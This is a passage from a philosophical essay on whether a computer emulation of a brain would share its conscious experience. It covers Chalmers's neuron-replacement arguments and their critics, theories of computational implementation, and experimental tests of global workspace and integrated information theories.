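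The outcome matters for the place of experience in nature. If Chalmers and Jackson are right, water is no precedent for an identity that nobody could deduce even from the complete physical facts, and a physicalist who is not a deflationist has to accept such an identity for experience as a brute truth. Chalmers compares this to theft, because elsewhere scientists treat connections they cannot derive as fundamental laws between different things. If Block and Stalnaker are right, scientists accept such identities all the time. The outcome matters less for the emulation, because on either view nobody could deduce its experience from the engineer's description. Block and Stalnaker think deduction does not yield even the identity of water, so it will not yield that of pain. Chalmers thinks it does yield the identity of water, but he agrees that it does not yield that of pain. Both views leave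 open whether experimenters could establish the bridge principle in some other way, as chemists did for water.

### Concepts of experience

Physicalists who accept that experience is special in this respect can try to explain why, and one popular explanation appeals to phenomenal concepts, which people have through undergoing or imagining the experiences the concepts are about. Block uses the example of a cramp. A person can think of it as a sudden involuntary contraction of a muscle, or can attend to the sensation and think "this thing in my leg". Both thoughts are about the same event, but nobody could deduce that from the words alone. The same may be true of the feeling of the cramp, which a neuroscientist might describe as an oscillation in the brain and the sufferer identifies by having it. On this account, Mary already knew about the brain state that is the experience of red, and when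 she leaves the room she acquires a second concept of it. She comes to know the same fact in a new way, so her story does not show that there are any facts beyond the physical ones.

The same reasoning would explain why zombies seem conceivable. If a physical concept and a phenomenal concept are not linked by definition, a person can apply one and deny the other without contradiction, even if both concern the same state and a zombie could never exist. Christopher Hill traces the apparent possibility of zombies to the different roles of the two kinds of concept. Chalmers replies that any judgement about possibility can be explained psychologically, including the correct judgement that there could be red squares, so Hill needs a reason to think that the judgement about zombies in particular is unreliable. Brian Loar compares phenomenal concepts with the ability to recognize a kind of thing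 on sight. Chalmers replies that in ordinary cases a concept based on recognition and a scientific concept can apply to the same thing because the first concept picks it out by an incidental feature, such as its look. Loar says that phenomenal concepts do not work through any such feature, so in Chalmers's view he loses his reason for thinking that a phenomenal concept and a scientific concept could apply to the same thing.

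If the physicalists win this argument, they will have shown that a gap in deduction is compatible with physicalism, but not which physical or functional state a given phenomenal concept picks out. Block says that his own account removes one puzzle about how a subjective and an objective concept could apply to the same property, but does not help anyone find the objective concept. The feeling of a cramp might be a particular kind of oscillation in living tissue, which an emulation in silicon does not have. Or it might be the functional state that the oscillation realizes, which the emulation may well have. A person with a cramp has both the oscillation and the functional state, and cannot tell which of them the feeling is by attending to it. Block later builds a harder problem on this point, and David Papineau suggests that the concept may be too vague to pick out one of the two.

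### The uses of logic

A logician can still find the hidden premises in arguments that go from a physical description to a conclusion about experience. "The copy has the same organization as the brain, so it has the same experiences" is invalid unless one adds the premise that organization suffices for experience. "It is only silicon, so it feels nothing" needs the premise that silicon cannot support experience. Anyone who makes either argument then has to give a reason for the added premise.

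She can also test a set of opinions for consistency. Suppose someone believes that spike timing suffices for experience, that a certain copy matches its original in spike timing, and that the copy feels nothing where the original feels pain. These opinions cannot all be true, although logic does not determine which to give up. Likewise, someone who takes "pain" to name the property of having some state that fills the role, and who grants that an emulation has such a state, cannot consistently doubt that the emulation is in pain.

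Logic also shows which theories are incompatible. Suppose two brains could match in spike timing but differ in their chemical signals. Then it can't be true both that spike timing suffices for experience and that any difference in chemical signals changes experience. Anyone who holds the second view must then accept that a person's experience could change while every spike, and so every word and movement that the spikes control, stayed the same.

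## The argument from replacing neurons one at a time

A person whose experience changed while every spike stayed the same could not report the change. Chalmers finds such a change conceivable but far too implausible to believe. In 1995 he used this implausibility in two thought experiments to argue that functional organization determines what a system experiences. In both, surgeons replace a patient's neurons with silicon chips. If the arguments succeed, an emulation can leave out anything that doesn't affect this organization.

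### Organizational invariance

Chalmers calls his conclusion the principle of organizational invariance. It holds that if a system has experiences, any system with the same functional organization, at a fine enough level of detail, has experiences of exactly the same kind. A level is fine enough if the organization at that level determines how the system would behave in any circumstances. He thinks that the level of neurons is probably fine enough for a brain, and that a coarser level might be.

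An engineer can use the clause about grain as a test. If a copy that reproduces only spike timing takes longer than the original to calm down after a fright, because it leaves out chemical signalling, then spike timing is too coarse a grain and the principle does not cover the copy. If spikes and chemical signals together determine everything the original would do, a copy that matches it in both can leave out metabolism. On this view, chemistry matters only insofar as it helps determine the organization, and the behavioural experiments that Zanichelli and colleagues describe could reveal which chemistry does.

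Opponents of the principle usually offer counterexamples. Ned Block imagined the population of China organized so that each person does the work of a neuron, and thought it bizarre that this would produce a group mind. Others imagine a silicon copy that sorts colours just as the original does, but whose experience of red things is like the original's experience of blue ones. Chalmers answers that it seems equally bizarre that a hundred billion neurons should produce experience, and yet they do. This answer doesn't settle whose intuitions are right, so he looks for a case in which denying the principle has consequences that are harder to accept.

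### Fading experience

Suppose the principle is false because silicon cannot support experience. Then there could be a silicon system, Robot, with the same organization as an ordinary man, Dave, but no experience. Surgeons turn Dave into a copy of Robot in small steps. First they replace one neuron with a chip that does the same job. Tiny devices fitted to the chip convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and convert the results back. Next they replace a neighbouring neuron and connect the two chips directly, so no chemistry is needed between them. They continue until no neurons are left. If other brain cells contribute to the organization, the surgeons replace those too.

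Dave's organization, and therefore his behaviour, stays the same throughout. Dave might be at a noisy basketball game with a throbbing headache, admiring the bright red and yellow uniforms. Robot, in the same seat, would say the same things about the uniforms and the headache, but by assumption would experience nothing. So experience must disappear somewhere along the series, either suddenly or gradually.

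If experience disappears suddenly, then replacing a single neuron removes an entire vivid scene, and the surgeons could turn the scene on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth. Chalmers objects that the point at which this happens would be arbitrary, and that the laws of nature would contain a jump unlike any found elsewhere. The surgeons could even replace parts inside that neuron, so that changing a few molecules would remove the whole scene.

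If experience disappears gradually along the series, then Joe, who is halfway along, has only faded experiences. Where Dave sees bright red, Joe perhaps sees a faint pink, and where Dave hears a roar, Joe hears a distant rumble. Yet Joe exclaims about the vivid colours and complains about the noise, because his organization is the same as Dave's. If making a judgement is a matter of functional role, he also sincerely judges that his experiences are vivid. Joe is therefore conscious, rational and attentive, but wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because in every familiar case conscious people who are thinking clearly can judge their own experiences fairly well. When someone's experience fades as he falls asleep, his ability to discriminate and respond fades too. Chalmers concludes that experience probably does not disappear along the series,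 so Robot probably has experiences too.

The argument has a logical form, but two of its premises are judgements of plausibility. One is that nature contains no jump of the kind sudden disappearance would require. The other is that a rational, conscious subject cannot be wrong about all of his experiences at once. Chalmers acknowledges that his arguments "do not constitute conclusive proof", and says that an opponent can still accept a sudden disappearance or a subject like Joe. He hopes to show that doing so has more drawbacks than the opponent had expected.

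John Searle describes the operation differently. His patient notices that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. This patient understands his experience correctly but cannot report it. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could constitute this horrified belief. The remaining neurons are doing what they did before, when they helped to support the belief that the uniforms were pretty, and Searle would hardly want to say that the chips support the new belief. Unless beliefs can change while everything in the head functions as before, the patient cannot come to believe that he is going blind.

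### Dancing experience

If the fading argument works, it shows that Robot has experiences, but not that they are like Dave's. If Robot sees blue where Dave sees red, the patients in between might see intermediate colours as vividly as Dave does, and none of them would be badly wrong about their own experiences. Chalmers therefore gives a separate argument against colour inversion.

Suppose that Dave sees red and his silicon copy sees blue. Between them is a series of patients whose brains are 10 per cent silicon, 20 per cent, and so on. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to lead from one to the other. So somewhere in the series are two patients who differ in at most a tenth of their brains, but whose experiences differ enough for one person to notice if he had both. Surgeons build the silicon version of that tenth, install it in the patient who still has neurons there,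 and add a switch that puts either the living circuit or the silicon one in control. They flip the switch while the patient looks at an apple. The apple he saw as red he now sees as blue, and if they keep flipping, it alternates between the two colours. Yet he notices nothing. Both circuits do the same job, so he does not show surprise, hesitate or think that something has changed.

Chalmers rules this out with the premise that a rational person who is paying attention can notice a large change in his own experience. He presents the premise as an empirical generalization and defends it by considering what would follow if it were false. The molecules in a living neuron change constantly while the neuron goes on doing the same work. If experience depended on such details, the colours everyone sees might already be shifting back and forth unnoticed. He admits that the argument does not exclude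 an inversion too slight for anyone to notice, or one at the unattended edge of vision. He also admits that surgeons cannot swap circuits between systems that run at very different speeds, although they could slow one system down first.

In 1995 Chalmers thought this the stronger of his two arguments. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports that Chalmers now prefers the fading qualia argument.

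Three years after the dancing argument appeared, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) gave one reason to distrust it. In *Let's Dance!*, they argue that Chalmers confuses a change in experience with an experience of change. Before the flip, a physical system that includes the living circuit sees red, and after the flip, a different system that includes the silicon circuit sees blue. It does not follow that either system experiences a change from red to blue. To notice a change, a person has to compare the present colour with a remembered one. Van Heuveln and colleagues think that people recall a colour by reactivating some of the mechanisms that produced the original experience, and these mechanisms belong to the circuit that the surgeons have just switched. The patient therefore sees the apple as blue and also remembers it as blue.

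This explains well how the patient could fail to notice, but it does not remove the oddity Chalmers points to. If the patient is the same subject before and after, his experience has changed completely while he was attending to it. Van Heuveln and colleagues decline to count subjects because they think any way of counting would assume an answer. Chalmers partly foresaw the difficulty and limited the switched part to about a tenth of the brain, since someone might reasonably say that switching half of it creates a new person, who would have no change to notice. Van Heuveln and colleagues' account of memory also implies that any alteration of brain tissue that affected present and remembered colours alike would go unnoticed, so a person who accepts the account cannot use memory to show that red looks to her as it did this morning. An opponent of Chalmers can respond that experience may depend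 on being living tissue of a certain type, which stays the same from one moment to the next, and not on the molecular details, which change. A chip could then make a difference that ordinary molecular change does not. Chalmers sees no principled place to draw such a line except at function, but biologists routinely distinguish types of tissue.

### Whether a subject could be so wrong

Eric Schwitzgebel rejects the premise about introspection that both arguments need. He points out that people disagree about how much they experience at a given moment. Some describe a wide and detailed visual field, along with sounds and the feeling of their shoes. Others say they experience only the one or two things they are attending to. He thinks the dispute is not merely verbal and that people's experiences do not differ this much. If so, many sane adults are badly wrong about how rich their experience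 is. One explanation is that a person who checks whether she feels her shoes may produce the feeling by checking, just as opening a refrigerator to see whether the light is on turns it on. If ordinary people can be this wrong about their own experience, Joe can be too.

Schwitzgebel argues against the dancing argument by citing experiments in which people overlook large changes in what they see. Some even fail to notice, after a brief interruption, that they are talking to a different person. He also thinks the example is set up so that introspection can't detect a change. Suppose, to simplify, that one region near the front of the brain monitors experience through signals from the visual areas at the back. If surgeons alter the visual areas but keep those signals the same, the monitoring region will register no change, whatever happens to the experience.

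A defender of Chalmers can say that ordinary errors are different because people can correct them. Someone who has missed a change in a picture sees it once a friend points it out, whereas Joe could never discover his mistake, however carefully he attended. This difference does make Joe stranger than anyone in the experiments, but his mistake is permanent only because the surgeons have preserved every signal that could have revealed it. Chalmers's evidence that introspection is reliable comes from people with their original neurons, and if the material matters to experience, there is no reason to expect introspection to remain reliable after the neurons are replaced.

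There are also patients who are blinded by brain damage but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their ability to form beliefs is impaired, while Joe reasons as well as anyone. Mogensen reports Block's reply that it is natural to say something has gone wrong in Joe too, since his introspection misses its target entirely. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because he functions as Dave does, and so assumes that the relevant kind of health depends only on function. Mogensen agrees that this part of the argument needs a firmer basis, but expects that one could be found, since something bizarre is obviously happening to Joe.

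### Whether experience could end without fading

Mogensen's own reply relies on two assumptions about experience rather than on claims about introspection. The first is that experience has vague boundaries, so some systems neither definitely have it nor definitely lack it. The second is that the brain activity behind experience is holistic, meaning that its parts support particular experiences only by belonging to a brain-wide pattern.

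Suppose that Dave's experience at the game is a particular pattern of brain activity, much as water is H2O and not just any clear liquid. As the surgeons proceed, the pattern remains, but it gradually becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity, since nobody can say exactly how much of a brain must consist of neurons. Mogensen compares this to admirers replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle bit by bit with gold. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of anyone else.

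In the same way, the patient definitely has Dave's vivid experience at the start of the series and definitely lacks it at the end, while in the middle it is indeterminate whether he has it. At no stage does he definitely have a different experience, such as seeing pale pink while claiming to see red, so his experience does not fade. Nor does it suddenly disappear, on the usual view that a statement about a borderline case is neither true nor false. It is not true of any particular neuron that the patient had the experience before the surgeons replaced it and lacked it afterwards. Joe may insist that he is conscious when this is indeterminate, but that does not conflict with the principle that conscious people judge their experiences well, since he is not definitely conscious.

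This reply faces a problem if the surgeons first replace all the neurons that handle vision. A biological theory would presumably imply that the patient loses his sight but keeps his hearing and his headache. He would then be conscious but wrong about being able to see, and Chalmers's argument would work again. Mogensen needs the assumption about holism to block this. If activity in the auditory areas supports hearing only as part of a pattern across the whole brain, then either the whole pattern still counts as brain activity and the patient has all of Dave's experiences, or it does not and he has none, or the matter is indeterminate. This implies that a patient with enough living tissue elsewhere would see normally with visual areas made entirely of silicon. A biologist who thinks silicon is the wrong material for experience may find that hard to accept.

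Chalmers thinks that experience has no borderline cases. Mogensen replies that a sharp boundary is hard to believe in, given that animals evolved gradually from single cells. Denying borderline cases also comes close to assuming the conclusion, since anyone who thinks that experience is a kind of brain activity already has reason to think it vague. Chalmers is in a weaker position on holism, because he accepts a closely related view of experience, with some qualifications. People often reject holism because they believe, like the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, that activity confined to the visual areas can support visual experience by itself. But a person may be unable to report such activity, which casts doubt on Chalmers's claim about introspection. Mogensen allows that there may be a way to avoid both difficulties. His reply shows that someone can believe that experience requires neurons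 without accepting a subject like Joe, though it does not show that this belief is true.

Some philosophers accept the sudden disappearance instead. Mogensen describes a sentence about bright yellow socks that someone writes over and over, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay equally bright until there is no writing left. Experience might likewise represent the same vivid scene until the activity that carries it gives out. Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez offer a mathematical model instead. Let H be how vivid an experience is, and let L rise and fall with the number of active neurons. They suppose that H changes over time at the rate

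LH + H³ − H⁵.

A vivid experience is steady when this rate is zero, which requires H² = ½(1 + √(1 + 4L)). As L falls to −¼, the steady value of H falls only to about 0.7. If L drops any further, the square root is no longer real, and H falls all the way to zero. A tiny loss of neurons can thus end a fairly vivid experience even though the underlying law is continuous. Mogensen objects that there is no reason to think vividness obeys this equation. He adds that H still passes through every value on its way down, and the equation alone does not determine whether that takes a moment or an hour. The model therefore weakens Chalmers's claim that a sudden end would need a discontinuous law, but it leaves a period, perhaps short, in which the patient's experience fades without his noticing.

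### Whether a chip could do a neuron's work

The argument assumes that a chip can replace a neuron without disturbing the rest of the brain. But a neuron responds to many chemicals as well as to spikes, changes its structure during learning, and depends on neighbouring cells for fuel. Perhaps only a neuron could do all of this, or perhaps what neurons do is uncomputable, so that no digital device could reproduce it.

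Chalmers replies that there is little evidence for uncomputability, and that it would not refute the principle anyway, because the principle only concerns systems that share an organization. If silicon cannot have the organization of a brain, the principle does not apply to silicon. Mogensen notes that the principle is even consistent with the view that only neurons and similar cells could ever form a system with that organization. Chalmers adds that a technical obstacle, such as a lack of room in the skull for the chip, would not affect the reasoning, since gradual replacement would surely be possible between some other pair of systems.

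The reply protects the principle but makes it less useful to the engineer, who wants to know what happens in a copy that matches the brain imperfectly. The principle doesn't apply to such a copy. It does help her that the chip need only reproduce whatever a neuron does that contributes to how the person would behave. Thought experiments cannot establish whether any chip could do this, so the question is one for neuroscience.

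### From chips to a program

In the thought experiment, a separate chip replaces each neuron, and the chips send signals to one another. In most proposals for emulation, a general-purpose computer instead stores numbers for each neuron, and a processor reads the numbers, calculates new ones and writes them back. A single processor would update the simulated neurons one at a time, and no wires would connect them.

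Chalmers extends his series of patients to cover this case. The surgeons now install tiny people instead of chips to do the work of neurons. These people gradually take over one another's tasks, each keeping written notes of the state of every neuron they are responsible for. In the end one clerk does everything, moving among an enormous collection of notes as a processor moves among memory locations. The behaviour stays the same, so if experience fades along the way, some patient is again wrong about all of their own experience. Chalmers concludes that the final system would have experiences if its causal organization were the same as the brain's, even though that organization is now "among a system of marks on paper". The clerk himself would not have these experiences, any more than a single neuron does.

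The condition about causal organization can be read in two ways. In the brain, one neuron's firing acts on the next through a synapse, whereas on paper, the note for one neuron affects the note for the next only because the clerk reads it and follows a rule. The notes have causal organization if this means only that a different first state would have led to a different second state, but not if it requires direct physical influence between the parts. For a similar reason, supporters of integrated information theory, which ties experience to the causal structure of the hardware itself, deny that an ordinary computer running an emulation would share the brain's experience.

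Searle remarks that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. He means that a program doesn't carry out a process just by describing it, and that this is also true of brains. Chandaria and colleagues contrast the hurricane with the calculator and answer that the remark assumes what it should prove. Still, Searle is right that calling something a brain simulation does not give it the organization of a brain. A climate model represents a storm because meteorologists read its numbers as temperatures and wind speeds. If a computer's numbers represented neurons only in that sense, whether the computer had experiences would depend on how people chose to read its memory.

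### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam took this worry further in 1988, arguing that every ordinary physical system realizes every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. For example, one automaton alternates between two states, A and B. A rock's exact physical condition never repeats, because its surroundings keep affecting it, so at four successive moments it is in four different conditions, r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock goes from A to B, back to A and again to B, as the automaton does. With a longer list of conditions, the same method works for an automaton as complicated as a person's brain. If realizing the right automaton were enough for experience, a rock would have every experience that anyone could have.

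Putnam took this as a reason to give up the idea that the mind is a kind of computation. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, concludes instead that philosophers need a better account of what it is for a physical system to implement a computation. The definitions of A and B record what the rock did, but an automaton's rules also cover what it would do in other states and with other inputs. If someone had breathed on the rock, it would have entered a condition that neither definition includes, and nothing ensures that it would then have done what the automaton does. A system implements an automaton only if it would follow the rules in those other cases too. Chalmers says that this requirement makes implementing a given automaton a very strong constraint. Rocks do not meet it, but a computer running an emulation may well do so, because changing the number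 stored for one neuron would change the numbers the program then calculates for others.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002), a rejoinder to Chalmers, Mark Bishop defends a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that, over a limited period, any open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a particular program. Even this weaker claim raises a problem. Suppose an emulation runs for one minute on a fixed set of inputs. How it would respond to other inputs has no effect on what happens in that minute, so it is puzzling how this could affect what the emulation feels. Tim Maudlin sharpened the puzzle with an imaginary machine, Olympia, with extra parts that would operate only if the inputs were different. Disconnecting those parts changes which computation the machine performs, but not anything that actually happens in it. Someone who thinks experience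 depends on computation has to either accept that disconnecting idle parts could end an experience or find a definition of realization under which idle parts do not matter.

### Intrinsic realization

In June 2026 a paper attempted such a definition. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, maintain that if experience depends on computation, it must depend on a computational structure that the system has through its own causal workings, not one that an observer reads into it. They separate four relations that the word "simulation" tends to blur:

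- A machine *simulates* a brain if people interpret its states as representing the brain's.
- It *implements* a computation if its physical states follow the computation's rules, for every input and disturbance the rules cover.
- It *realizes* the computation if, in addition, those states are real divisions in the machine, which make a difference to how it responds when someone interferes with it.
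- It *duplicates* the brain if it also has the same physical make-up.

They hold that only realization matters for experience. A simulation may also be a realization, so they think it is a mistake to infer from the word "simulation" that a system feels nothing.

They illustrate the difference with a tiny machine that has two internal parts, x and y, each either 0 or 1. At every step it receives an input u and outputs the value of x. It then updates itself by the rules

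x(t+1) = y(t) and y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t),

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and otherwise gives 0. If both parts start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, the first four outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0. If an experimenter forces y to 0 at the second step, the third output becomes 0 instead of 1. Four other devices can reproduce some or all of the machine's behaviour.

| Device | Same outputs on one recorded run | Same outputs for every input | Same response when someone changes an inner part |
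|---|---|---|---|
| A player that repeats one recorded run | Yes | No | No |
| A table that lists the right output for every series of inputs | Yes | Yes | No |
| A one-way circuit with a separate part for x and y at each step | Yes | Yes, up to a fixed number of steps | No |
| Two lasting registers that follow the same rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the device with two registers realizes the original machine in Kanai and Ma's sense. The table of outputs doesn't, because no part of it does what y does. The one-way circuit doesn't either, because it spreads the work of y over many parts, each used once, so holding y at 0 for several steps would mean interfering with all of them together. The example shows that a device can match every output and still lack the inner organization, though no one supposes that such a machine is conscious.

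It also exposes a weakness in Chalmers's clause about grain. A brain described as a single part with an immense number of states has an organization that fixes all its behaviour. A sufficiently large table of outputs would match the brain at that grain, if we group together states that lead to the same behaviour in all circumstances. Taken literally, the clause makes the principle cover the table as well, although Chalmers plainly has in mind descriptions with many interacting parts. The fading argument cannot easily settle whether the principle should cover it. If surgeons replaced Dave's brain region by region with such tables, his behaviour would not change, but it is doubtful whether the patients at the intermediate stages would still be making judgements about their experience, and without such judgements they could not be misjudging it.

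To handle the Olympia case, Kanai and Ma require that the parts responsible for a system's possible responses also take part in what it actually does. The register for y meets this requirement because the machine reads and rewrites it at every step, but Olympia's spare parts do not. The requirement is a sensible way to exclude the troublesome cases. But it is a condition on what counts as realization, so someone who agrees with Bishop can accept it and still ask why experience should depend on how a part would have responded to an input it never received.

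Kanai and Ma prove that if experience depends only on a system's intrinsic organization, then a machine that realizes a brain's organization has the same experiences as the brain. They acknowledge that this follows almost at once from their definitions and that they assume the connection between organization and experience. Someone who thinks experience requires biological chemistry can accept the proof and reject the assumption, though Kanai and Ma ask such a critic to name the structure that the machine lacks. That request is fair if the critic thinks chemistry matters because of what it does, but less fair if the critic thinks the material itself matters, since an answer in terms of structure would already give up that view.

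Since no emulation will match a brain exactly, they also consider approximate copies. Suppose that, for some fixed number K, a difference of size d in organization never changes experience by more than K × d. Then a close enough copy has nearly the same experience. Nobody knows whether such a K exists or how to measure either kind of difference, and someone who believes that experience disappears suddenly as neurons are replaced would deny that K exists.

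A definition of realization can exclude Putnam's rock, recordings and mere descriptions, and an engineer can use it to decide what to check in a real computer, but it does not ensure that each system realizes only one mind. Shagrir argues in *Minds and Machines* that the available theories of implementation allow one physical system to implement several complex automata at once. If implementing the right automaton suffices for a mind, such a system might have several minds. Kanai and Ma likewise leave open whether a system can have experience at more than one grain at a time, and whether an ordinary stored-program computer would realize the organization of the brain it simulates. Their criteria also do not select the grain that matters for experience, which they leave to experiment. An emulation may match the brain's spikes but not its metabolism, and descriptions of spikes and of metabolism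 may both pick out real divisions in the brain.

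## The view that experiment will settle it, as it settled what water is

Kanai and Ma leave the choice of grain to experiment. John Searle, who disagrees with them about computers, also thinks that experiment has to decide. His Chinese room thought experiment, published in 1980, describes a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough to produce a mind, but he allowed that a machine other than a brain could produce one if it had causal powers equivalent to the brain's. Whether a given machine has these powers is "an empirical question", in words that Block quotes from him. Searle expected water pipes and toilet paper to lack them, but he presented this too as an empirical claim, and he said he had no a priori proof that silicon chips lack them.

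Searle was writing about intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things, but he held that intentionality requires consciousness, so the same view applies to experience. On this view, nobody can learn from a definition or a thought experiment whether an emulation may leave out metabolism. Researchers must discover which of the brain's causal powers produce experience and then check whether the computer has them. Searle was less clear about how they could do this. He suggested to Block in conversation that if he were the machine, he would know from his own case whether he was conscious. Block replies that even if true, this does not make the claim testable in any ordinary sense. A better model for the research is the way chemists found out what water is.

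### How scientists confirm an identity

Block illustrates the method by explaining why ice floats. In a molecule of H2O, the oxygen atom has two pairs of electrons that attract hydrogen atoms in neighbouring molecules. In warm water the molecules move too fast for these bonds to last. As the molecules slow down, more of the bonds hold, until each oxygen atom has four hydrogen atoms around it, two of its own and two from its neighbours. The molecules then form a lattice with a lot of empty space in it, which makes ice less dense than the liquid, so it floats. Water starts to expand shortly before it freezes because parts of the lattice are already forming.

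The explanation relies on three identities: water is H2O, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, and freezing is the formation of the lattice. Suppose a cautious chemist accepted only that the two things in each pair always go together. She could explain why something that accompanies ice floats on something that accompanies liquid water, but not why ice floats on water. She would also have to explain these correlations. Someone who accepts the identities has neither problem. Block concludes that scientists accept such identities by inference to the best explanation, because the identities explain more than the alternatives do and raise no new puzzles.

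Some philosophers think we can use a simpler method, at least for substances, by observing that water and H2O are always in the same place. Block replies that nobody can establish this without already assuming that water is H2O. For example, the air above a glass of water contains single H2O molecules that have escaped from the surface. A chemist will say there is water in that air only if she already believes that a molecule of H2O is a bit of water.

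Neuroscientists could reason about experience in the same way. Francis Crick and Christof Koch once proposed that visual experience depends on a certain kind of oscillation between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. If this oscillation began and ended when the experience did, and if its properties explained why the experience has its effects, researchers would have some reason to say that the experience is the oscillation. They would not need to deduce this from the meaning of "seeing orange", and the failure of such deductions would not count against it. This is the best reason for optimism about experiment, because it offers a way to support a bridge principle without relying on definitions or on judgements about what is too strange to believe.

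### Experience as a natural kind

People recognized water as a clear, drinkable liquid before they knew any chemistry. Once chemists had identified it as H2O, they could correct the signs they had started from, because ice is also H2O but is not a liquid. In *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, Shea (2012) proposes to study experience in the same way, as a natural kind, meaning a natural property that supports many reliable predictions from one case to the next. Someone who finds that one glass of water dissolves sugar can expect the same of another, because both contain H2O. Shea assumes that experience is physical in a broad sense that includes functional properties, so his method favours neither chemistry nor organization at the outset.

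Researchers begin with clear cases, in which a person says that she sees a red cube, presses a button to show that she has seen it, uses the information to plan what to do, or remembers it later. Shea treats each of these as a sign that can mislead. Researchers then look for other features that are common in the clear cases and rare elsewhere. For example, if a tone is still sounding when a puff of air hits the eye, people learn to blink at the tone whether or not they can report the connection. If the tone stops shortly before the puff, they seem to learn only if they can report it. In another test, an experimenter briefly shows the word "frigid", then the letters "fri", and asks for any other word that begins that way. People who consciously saw the first word avoid it, while those who did not tend to say "frigid".

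Shea would gather as many such tests as possible, along with measurements of brain activity, and look for groups of results that occur together. Neurologists did this with the language problems that follow brain damage. Some patients understand speech but talk haltingly and without grammar, while others talk fluently but understand little. Each set of symptoms turned out to go with damage to a particular region.

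Shea mainly wants to find out whether people can have an experience when the information in it is not available to guide speech, planning and memory. If all the tests fall into one group, experience and availability probably always go together. If they fall into two, one group may mark experiences that the person cannot report. Shea admits that this group might instead mark a stage of processing that comes before experience, and says that further evidence would be needed to tell which.

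Shea uses the history of genetics to argue that research that starts from people's reports can show that someone had an experience she could not report. Biologists first identified genes by the patterns in which traits pass from parents to offspring. After they discovered DNA, they could recognize genes that do not follow those patterns. A numerical example shows that research on experience could make a similar revision without contradiction. Take 1,000 cases in which a person shows none of the usual signs of having seen something, and suppose that she did see it in 30 of them. The absence of the signs is then a good guide, wrong only 3 per cent of the time. But suppose a brain measurement is positive in 20 of the 1,000 cases, and 18 of those 20 are among the 30. A person with no signs and a positive measurement then probably did have the experience. The example does not show that any measurement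 is this good. Researchers would have to trust the measurement because it belongs to a group of tests whose results agree in the clear cases.

Block thinks experience may differ from water because being available for report might be part of what experience is, whereas no scientist thinks that our ability to detect water is part of what water is. Shea replies that scientists have resolved such doubts before. It once seemed possible that sharing certain DNA makes two animals members of one species, but biologists later concluded that common descent does, and that similar DNA is only a sign of it.

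These replies are convincing about human experience, but emulation raises a question that Shea's method does not answer. Suppose all the tests fall into one group, and experience always occurs with availability. Experience might then be the availability itself, which a computer can have, or the physical state that makes the information available in human brains, which a computer may lack. Shea says choosing between such possibilities is "not straightforwardly empirical".

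### A test of two theories

Experiments have begun to distinguish between theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, a person experiences something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts information about it widely. A sudden amplification called ignition starts the broadcast. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a system's power to influence itself as a whole, measured by a quantity called phi. Its supporters expect phi to be highest in a region towards the back of the cortex.

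*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint test by the Cogitate consortium. Supporters of both theories and researchers committed to neither agreed in advance on the experiment, the predictions and what would count as failure. Only the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. They developed their analysis methods on a third of the sample and ran the final tests on the rest.

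The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for a few target images, such as a particular face, so the researchers could compare images that mattered to the task with those that did not. The team scanned 120 participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging and recorded the magnetic fields produced by the brains of 102 others. The remaining 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

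| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about the image? | Mainly at the back | At the front as well | The back held the image's category and orientation; the front held category but little about orientation |
| How long does it hold the information? | As long as the person sees the image | In bursts at the front when the image appears and when it vanishes | Activity at the back lasted as long as the image; the front generally showed no burst when the image vanished |
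| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back with one another, throughout | Higher visual areas with the front | No lasting synchrony within the back; some between the front and early visual areas |

The difference in the first row was large. A computer using the electrodes at the back could tell faces from objects with over 95 per cent accuracy for about as long as the image lasted. With those at the front, its accuracy was about 70 per cent, and only for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The missing burst at the end counts against workspace theory, and the missing synchrony counts against integrated information theory. As *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out, poor equipment cannot explain the missing burst, because the same sites at the front responded strongly when the image appeared. Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data,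 and supporters of integrated information theory claimed success on two of their three predictions.

Ferrante and colleagues explain why the theories could survive the experiment. Each theory has a mathematical or computational core and a further claim about where in the brain to find what the core describes. The experiment tested the claims about location, which a theorist can change while keeping the core. The core matters more for an emulation. A supporter of workspace theory can say that a computer has a workspace wherever its parts are, and a supporter of integrated information theory can deny that an ordinary computer has enough phi, no matter where the brain's phi is.

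The study has another limit, which a larger sample would not remove. Testing whether something matters requires comparing cases with and without it. Activity at the front of the brain rises and falls while a person goes on seeing a face, so an experiment can test a theory that links this activity to seeing the face. But every participant's neurons burned fuel and released neurotransmitters throughout, so the study could not test whether experience requires either process. Similarly, a chemist who had only ever seen water in copper pots could discover that it freezes when cold, but not whether it needs copper to freeze. Brain activity that regulates blood pressure also uses fuel, and nobody feels it, which shows that metabolism is not sufficient for experience, though it could still be necessary.

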